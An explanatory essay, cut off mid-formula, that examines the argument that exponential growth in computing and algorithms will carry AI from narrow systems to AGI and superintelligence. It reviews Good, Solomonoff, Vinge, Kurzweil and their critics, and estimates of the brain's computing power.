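# Could exponential technological growth carry narrow AI to general and superhuman intelligence?

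## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

The argument from exponential growth is a family of long-standing arguments in computer science and futures studies that machines will overtake human intelligence. Computing power has multiplied by a roughly constant factor each year for decades, and the methods for turning that power into AI have improved in much the same way. AI systems become more able as their developers give them more computing power and better methods. Some programs can only play chess or sort photographs, but others can now write, code and prove theorems, and there is no obvious reason why improvement should stop at the human level. Proponents conclude that if the growth continues, specialised systems will be followed by general ones, and then by systems far more intelligent than any person.

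### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI means a system that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and cannot transfer that ability elsewhere. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human player but does nothing else. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) adds the need for retraining on each new task as a practical mark of narrowness.

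A narrow system can be very strong. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", grades systems on both performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median adult who has the skill) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A system is narrow if it handles a clearly bounded set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By these definitions, the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "emerging". *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) makes the same point with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but extremely narrow. More computing power could improve a system's performance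 indefinitely without making it any more general.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means a system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. This is close to the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter instead defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares this with a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform at top expert level on essentially every cognitive task, which he notes no human does.

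These differences in definition change forecasts considerably. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

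Whether an AGI already exists is in dispute, and the usual candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI years earlier, to the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text), because he considers them already general, if weak. Ethan Mollick tried a newer model from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2, for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) and called it "almost" AGI. He measured it against most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and still found areas where it fell well behind people. A few writers deny that these systems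 are general at all. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) classes all generative AI as narrow, which is hard to reconcile with the range of things one such model can now do. The main open question is whether these systems perform well enough on enough tasks to count as AGI.

Superintelligence means a system far better than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Nobody has shown a system that meets either definition.

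Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no machine can yet drive a car in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. The two men were largely addressing different questions. The proof is an extraordinary result, but it is in one field, and superintelligence also needs breadth. Alpöge had also steered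 the project towards a promising approach, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). LeCun's example does test breadth, but driving is a physical task, and Morris and colleagues deliberately don't require a general system to perform physical tasks.

### The five premises

Definitions say where the road is supposed to end. They give no reason to think that anything is travelling along it. For that the argument needs five premises:

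1. **Growth.** Computing power and algorithmic efficiency grow exponentially.
2. **Returns.** More of them yields more ability.
3. **Generality.** The added ability becomes general, instead of piling up inside separate specialisms.
4. **No ceiling.** Human level is no upper limit for machines.
5. **Duration.** The growth lasts long enough to carry AI from where it is to superintelligence.

The growth premise concerns quantities that engineers can count. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until it scores well at its task, and training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Aguirre put it at about 10^25 to 10^26 for the leading models of early 2025. He estimates that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years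 to match it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets last year's score with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

The growth premise is not about intelligence. A calculator program running on a computer ten billion times faster is still a calculator. The premise could be entirely true even if nobody had ever written a program that learns.

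The returns premise links technological growth to AI capability, and researchers mostly test it with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks are useful, but their scores can depend heavily on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the test organisers' standard software and 99.9% in a version that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. Sarma and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks tend to saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems get close to full marks and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

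A rising score is also weak evidence for the generality premise, because the tests cover human ability unevenly. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on each. They find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking). A system's scores can therefore rise on every popular leaderboard without showing how it compares with people on those four faculties.

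The conclusion needs all five premises, as removing them one at a time shows. Without exponential growth, AI might still reach superintelligence in slow increments, but the argument would give no reason to expect it within decades. Without returns, computers would become much faster but no more intelligent. Returns could also fail in a weaker way. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in ability takes a constant multiple of the previous step's compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress.

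Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers could probably train a narrow system that does it better than a human. In the world without generality, they have built ten thousand of these systems and computers are still getting faster, but there is no AGI because none of the systems can take on a task its developers did not foresee.

If AI could not exceed human level, people could still run a great many AI systems that never tire, each about as intelligent as a person. That would change the economy enormously, but it would fall short of the argument's conclusion that AI becomes superhuman. A ceiling at human level would be an odd coincidence, though. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". If technological growth ends early, AI will stop at whatever level it has reached.

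A chain like this is weaker than it feels. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each the figure is 59. (Superintelligence could still arrive by some other route; these are odds on the argument.)

### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time never changes. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16 after four years and 1,024 after ten. People use "exponential" loosely to mean "fast", but exponential growth can be very slow, as in a savings account that earns one per cent a year.

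To turn a doubling time into a yearly factor, divide 12 by the doubling time in months and raise 2 to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A seemingly small disagreement over a doubling time can lead to very different forecasts for a few years out. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and about 35-fold in three. One that doubles every 4 months grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three.

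Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on. It reaches 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18, 8 after 21 and 16 after 22 and a half. The infinitely many remaining doublings all happen before month 24, when the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The "technological singularity" is named after it, though many writers now use the word for any very rapid take-off. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so real growth can follow a hyperbolic curve only for a limited time.

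Growth that looks exponential at first usually follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which flattens towards a ceiling. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with one that starts out growing at the same pace but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
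| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

For the first three years the two stay within about 7 per cent of each other, a gap much smaller than the noise in real measurements of AI progress. By year ten they differ by a factor of eleven.

### A trend that people push, or a loop that pushes itself

Writers who make the argument often slide between two versions of it, and an objection that sinks one may leave the other untouched.

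In the trend version, growth continues because manufacturers build better chips, companies buy more of them, and researchers find better methods. AI is the product of this effort and need not contribute to it. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known general statement that technologies improve exponentially. The trend version relies on all five premises as stated. It depends most on growth and duration, since money, electricity and research effort must all keep up until the machines are superintelligent.

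In the feedback version, AI itself comes to drive the growth. Systems that can do AI research find better algorithms, which produce better systems, which do the next round of research faster. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. The human-driven trend then has to last only until AI can take over a large share of AI research, a much earlier point than the trend version requires. After that, the loop is meant to produce both the growth and its duration, which the trend version has to assume.

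The argument also depends less on the generality premise at the start. AI research is a family of tasks, and a system might be superb at it while remaining mediocre at law or nursing. The research could produce broader ability later. The premises about returns and the absence of a ceiling matter more. Each gain in ability has to produce a further gain, and this loop has to continue after the systems it produces have surpassed the people who started it.

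The feedback version also needs a claim not among the five listed, that AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. If the two grow at the same rate, the feedback loop still runs, but progress stays exponential or slows, and never becomes hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues describe the two tendencies as racing each other, and warn that the difference between their rates is hard to measure reliably in the early phase. They think the automation of AI research has only just begun.

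## How did Good, Vinge and Kurzweil get from growth curves to superintelligence?

The feedback version came first, and it owed almost nothing to growth curves. It started from a definition.

### Good's argument from design

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human designer. It could therefore design a better machine than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine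 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good had a fairly tight argument that a machine could improve on human designs. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, its best design should beat theirs. But the argument doesn't establish how large the improvements would be. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of intelligence, its successor gains a half, the next gains a quarter, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but none ever reaches 2. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this, and Good didn't argue that they wouldn't.

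He also had to explain where the first ultraintelligent machine would come from, and he reasoned from cost. He thought it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary human intelligence, but that if someone could do it, double the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. Good (1962) had made a longer series of cost comparisons three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby should then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more. These comparisons assume that machine intelligence has no ceiling at the human level. Good considered that there might be one, in which case he expected machines to translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but to produce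 mostly uninspired work by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

In the 1962 essay, Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965, his guess was that someone would more likely than not build it within the twentieth century. His technical predictions have held up much better than his dates. He expected a vast artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement and is very good with language, which fairly describes the leading systems of 2026.

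### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, supplied the growth curve that Good had left out. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that machines with roughly human problem-solving ability already exist, and that people keep buying more of them to do computer science. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

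d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as this spending can buy new members. In the second, the percentage growth of computing power per dollar is proportional to the community's size, with A as the constant of proportionality. Solomonoff assumed that computing costs halve every four years if the community's size stays constant, which makes A about 0.173.

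Put together, the equations give

dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2

The square makes this growth hyperbolic. It would be exponential if the community grew at a rate proportional to c. A community ten times as large eventually grows about a hundred times as fast, because it has more researchers at work and can buy more of them per dollar. For any positive spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, that takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

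Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the field's researchers, would have cost $100 billion. At his halving rate, the price would fall to about $100 million after forty years. The process would then start in 2025 and, with spending of $10 million a year, reach the infinity in about 2036.

He was more careful with this result than many who came after him. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he was most doubtful of the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever. He claimed only that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also thought that somebody first had to find a general theory of problem solving, which he said could take anything from 1 to 50 years, so hardware did not set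 the timetable.

### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name, the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Mainly because of this trend, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

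Vinge used the hardware curve to estimate when the first superhuman intelligence would arrive, and Good's feedback loop to describe what would follow. Once such intelligence drives progress, he saw "no reason" why it would not create still more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last. He compared the change to the arrival of human thought, which let people test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

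Hardware growth doesn't fully support this argument. Vinge thought that writing the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts, so the machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware trend can therefore suggest the earliest plausible date but not the latest, yet Vinge's forecast window has a firm end. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. Faster chips lead most directly to the weak kind, but a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight.

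Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Brains might have far more computing power than most researchers thought, as much as ten orders of magnitude more than the computers of the day. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. There would be some very powerful computers, but no machine would ever become conscious. Hardware did not level off in this way, and the period he forecast runs until 2030.

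### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil put the growth curve at the centre of the argument. Like many portraits of him, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) stresses his record as an engineer, crediting him with dozens of patents, including some for early text-recognition software and devices for blind people. In 2001 he set out to explain why exponential growth in technology should last.

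In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepted that any particular technology follows an S-curve. But he argued that as one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. They spanned five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

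The points rose faster than a simple exponential. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. Kurzweil explained this with a model in which the power of computers is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers engineers already have, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, knowledge accumulates faster and the growth rate itself increases, which he called "double exponential" growth.

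His fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000. Its doubling time is about 14 months in that year and 11 months by 2023. The formula never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil said that his singularity is not a mathematical one. But the second exponential strongly affects his dates. Under the full formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains in about 2049. If growth had continued at the formula's rate for 2000, this would happen in about 2068.

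Machines in Solomonoff's model speed up research only once they can do it themselves, whereas in Kurzweil's they have been speeding it up since the mechanical tabulators of 1890, as tools for people who do the thinking. Kurzweil's model leaves out any tendency for each improvement to be harder to find than the last. His main evidence that new technologies will keep arriving is that one arrived in time on each of the four previous occasions.

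### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. He said this would be "necessary but not sufficient", since a machine also needs the software of intelligence. He thought the most compelling way to get that software was to scan a brain in detail and copy its design. He expected scanners to keep improving exponentially, and robots the size of blood cells to be able to record the brain from inside by 2030. Once a machine reached human level, he argued, it would "necessarily soar past it", because computers calculate faster than neurons, remember more reliably and can copy what one of them has learned to all the others.

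Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by written conversation, by 2029, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He based the second date on the growth of computing power. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so a trillion dollars a year would buy 10^35. Ten billion human brains, at a revised estimate of 10^16 each, come to 10^26 in all. One year's new hardware would then have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined, and he set the singularity at that point. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates.

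Kurzweil's arithmetic is correct, but it covers only calculations. To conclude that there will be a billion times more intelligence, he has to assume that calculations per second measure intelligence once suitable software exists. This is the strongest form of the returns premise, and the price curve provides no evidence for it. The 2029 date has a different weakness, because it depends on progress in brain science or AI software, for which he had no data comparable to his 49 data points.

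### Urban's staircase

Many people met these ideas through the blogger Tim Urban. Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, combined Kurzweil's accelerating returns with three successive stages: artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. The first of his two posts had 22,000 shares on social media when the second came out, according to *The AI Revolution*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, summarised the step to superintelligence. A machine at the level of a "village idiot" improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level, after which further improvements become easier and larger.

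Urban wrote that each new narrow system "quietly adds another brick" to the road to general and superhuman AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, liked the posts but objected to this claim in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He pointed out that most narrow methods had turned out to be dead ends, which worked for a while before other methods replaced them. The number of narrow successes therefore doesn't measure progress towards AGI.

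Muehlhauser also questioned the speed of the last step in one of Urban's scenarios, where a machine goes from human level to 170,000 times human intelligence in 90 minutes. He argued that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster. Even a one-second test is slow for a machine that thinks this fast. He still expected self-improvement to produce most of the progress from AGI to superintelligence, but thought human engineers would drive progress until shortly before AGI. On this view, the argument from growth trends applies below human level and the argument from self-improvement applies above it, which is more defensible than treating the whole path as one continuous progression.

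### Did Kurzweil choose his points?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered that adding points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether anyone could name a calculating device from about 1901 with better price-performance than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because speed and price are measurable and no choice of machines could hide a rise of that size. It is weaker on the exact shape of the curve, since a few unusual machines could still make a simple exponential look like a double one.

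The answer works much less well for Kurzweil's other major chart, which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots the shrinking gap between one milestone and the next. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled some of the data, became one of the chart's harshest critics. Choosing milestones is a matter of judgement, and anyone who lists important events will divide the last century more finely than the last ice age, because people know far more about it. This alone makes the gaps shrink towards the present. Kurzweil pooled fifteen lists to show that the pattern did not depend on one person's taste, but people living at about the same time had drawn up nearly all of them, so the lists shared this bias towards recent events.

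Modis also argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential. Nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and the milestones fit an S-curve that is now near its steepest point about as well as they fit explosive growth. He also objected to Kurzweil's claim that the curve has a "knee", where it suddenly turns upwards. Modis is right that an exponential has no knee, because its growth factor is the same everywhere and the position of the apparent bend depends on the chart's scale. Kurzweil made the same mistake when he described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth.

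Modis returned to the question in 2021. He wrote that, on the exponential trend, the previous twenty years should have brought five milestones as important as the transistor or nuclear energy, and he found none. Someone writing in 2026 would probably count modern AI, which still leaves the total short of five, though the count again depends on who is doing it. A simpler problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general, which Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000 would need. Muehlhauser noted that several economists and other writers think innovation outside information technology has slowed. The argument for superintelligence doesn't need the milestone chart and is stronger without it.

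### How the hardware predictions turned out

Forecasts of computing power for a given price can be checked, unlike forecasts of milestones. Kurzweil's dates for supercomputers were close. He predicted that one would reach 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2010, and a Chinese computer, Tianhe-2, passed that speed in 2013, according to the Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines by a standard test.

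Kurzweil's dates for cheap computing were much too early. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary 32-bit precision, and about 6.6 × 10^14 with the less precise 8-bit numbers that many neural networks can use. The 8-bit figure is arguably the fairer one to use, because Kurzweil assumed that neural-network calculations would cost much less than conventional ones.

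| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 per second in a supercomputer (2001 essay) | 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| 10^16 per second for $1,000 (2005 book) | about 2020 | 2022 card short by a factor of 15 (8-bit) to 120 (32-bit) |
| 2 × 10^16 per second for $1,000 (2001 essay) | about 2023 | Same card short by a factor of 30 (8-bit) to 240 (32-bit) |

Measured from the formula's figure for 2000, the card represents a doubling every 15 to 18 months, which is very fast exponential growth sustained for over two decades. But the doubling time did not fall below a year, as Kurzweil's second exponential required. Supercomputers did better partly because governments could spend more on each machine, which does not lower the price of a calculation. Kurzweil had also expected nanotube circuits to be the successor technology, but they stayed in the laboratory. Makers of graphics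 chips instead got much of the gain by running thousands of simple processors in parallel on ordinary silicon.

Kurzweil's wider record is harder to score. In 2010 he assessed his own predictions and found 86 per cent of them correct. Muehlhauser reported that independent graders gave a much lower figure, but still guessed that the record was "pretty impressive". There was no other futurist to compare Kurzweil with, because nobody else had written down so many specific technological forecasts over several decades.

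### The complexity brake

Even if the hardware forecasts had been perfect, someone would still have had to write the software. This worried even people who expected an intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute, a research group studying how such an explosion could turn out well, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law would not solve it.

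Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the fullest case against a near singularity in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that the law of accelerating returns is a generalisation from the past, not a physical law, and so could stop holding. To write software with human-level intelligence, researchers would first need a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. Progress towards that understanding tends to slow as it advances, an effect they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists look into a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases they find, and the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. AI programs at the time were also still brittle and narrow.

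Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He wrote that nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. He argued that technology might be predictable in the same way, even though individual inventions are not. He then tried to put a limit on the complexity of the brain's design. The human genome, once compressed, holds about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. That is too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, so he concluded that the design must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also denied that software stands still, citing a standard planning problem on which better algorithms had brought a 43,000-fold speed-up over fifteen years, against about 1,000-fold from faster processors.

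Kurzweil's genome argument shows less than he wanted. A genome is a recipe for growing a brain, and it can be short because cells and chemistry carry out most of the process. A scientist has to understand those too to predict what the genome produces. The comparison with gases is weaker still. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules, whereas Kurzweil had about five computing technologies and no such derivation.

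Even so, later developments count against Allen and Greaves's main point. Developers built systems that write, program and prove theorems without first obtaining a scientific theory of human cognition. They trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks learned much of what nobody knew how to write down. The brake may well have slowed brain science, but AI advanced by a different method. Kurzweil had thought copying a scanned brain was the most compelling approach, which nobody used, but he had mentioned neural nets among the alternatives. He expected them, combined with other methods, to learn language and then read all the world's literature, and he predicted that they would become able to understand what they read in the 2010s.

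## Does matching the brain's computing power predict human-level AI?

Forecasters can use exponential growth in computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if they know how much computing power it needs. They took this number from the human brain, the one thing that certainly has human-level intelligence. Katja Grace (2015) gave the usual reason. Researchers disagree about how much hardware matters to AI, but given the range of possibilities, human-level AI seems unusually likely to arrive when hardware matches the brain.

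An estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't have to be very accurate to give a rough date for when computers will match it. If computing power doubles every year, it grows tenfold in about 3.3 years, so an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only about ten years.

### Scaling up from the retina

The best-known estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did similar work. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, ten times a second, and each report marks an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

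1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a general computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

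The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), because the retina is flat and highly specialised and the rest of the brain might compute quite differently. He also put the brain at only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but his own numbers make it too large. When he counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, he got 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might be atypical, but said the error could go either way.

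Moravec predicted that computers with this power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. The hardware arrived nearly on schedule. The graphics card that fell far short of Kurzweil's forecast performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second, which almost meets Moravec's forecast, although his instructions and the card's operations are not quite the same unit.

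### Counting synapses

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its signals. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit, because the brain seems to contain much redundancy, and used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower limit.

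The most thorough estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, after consulting more than 30 experts. The method he trusted most also counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each signal. The product is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Bostrom's upper limit is also 10^17, but he reached it by assuming that synapses pass on signals at least a hundred times as often.

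| Source | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Retina for the lower limit, synapses for the upper | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Scaling up from several brain regions, then rounding up for caution | 10^16 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Mainly signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He gave little weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also stressed that these figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy.

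Bostrom's hardware forecasts were accurate. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku, which Carlsmith put at about 4 × 10^17, was running by 2020. But human-level AI did not arrive with either machine. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that the hardware had passed Moravec's figure without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

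He had guessed that neuroscience would reveal enough of the brain's learning methods by about 2012 for programmers to copy them. He also doubted that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, would work well for large ones, but developers have since used it to train every leading language model.

### From running a mind to training one

These estimates cover the computing power needed to run a finished mind. Building one by machine learning takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A forecaster who only compares computers with an adult brain therefore leaves out training, which requires more computation than running the finished system.

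Ajeya Cotra (2020) focused her forecast on training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also written for Open Philanthropy, she estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from AGI because it is defined by effects on the world rather than performance on tasks.

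Cotra had no direct way to know how much training compute such a model would need, so she estimated it using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is a human lifetime. Cotra allowed 32 years, or about a billion seconds, for growing up. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 in that time. She raised this considerably, to a median of about 10^28 FLOP, because engineers' first designs are usually much less efficient than nature's.

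At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that they averaged the computing power of a nematode worm. This gives a total of about 10^41 FLOP.

Three of the other anchors start from existing neural networks. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much information as a person does in a second. For text, this is three or four words. She then estimated the training compute as

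training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

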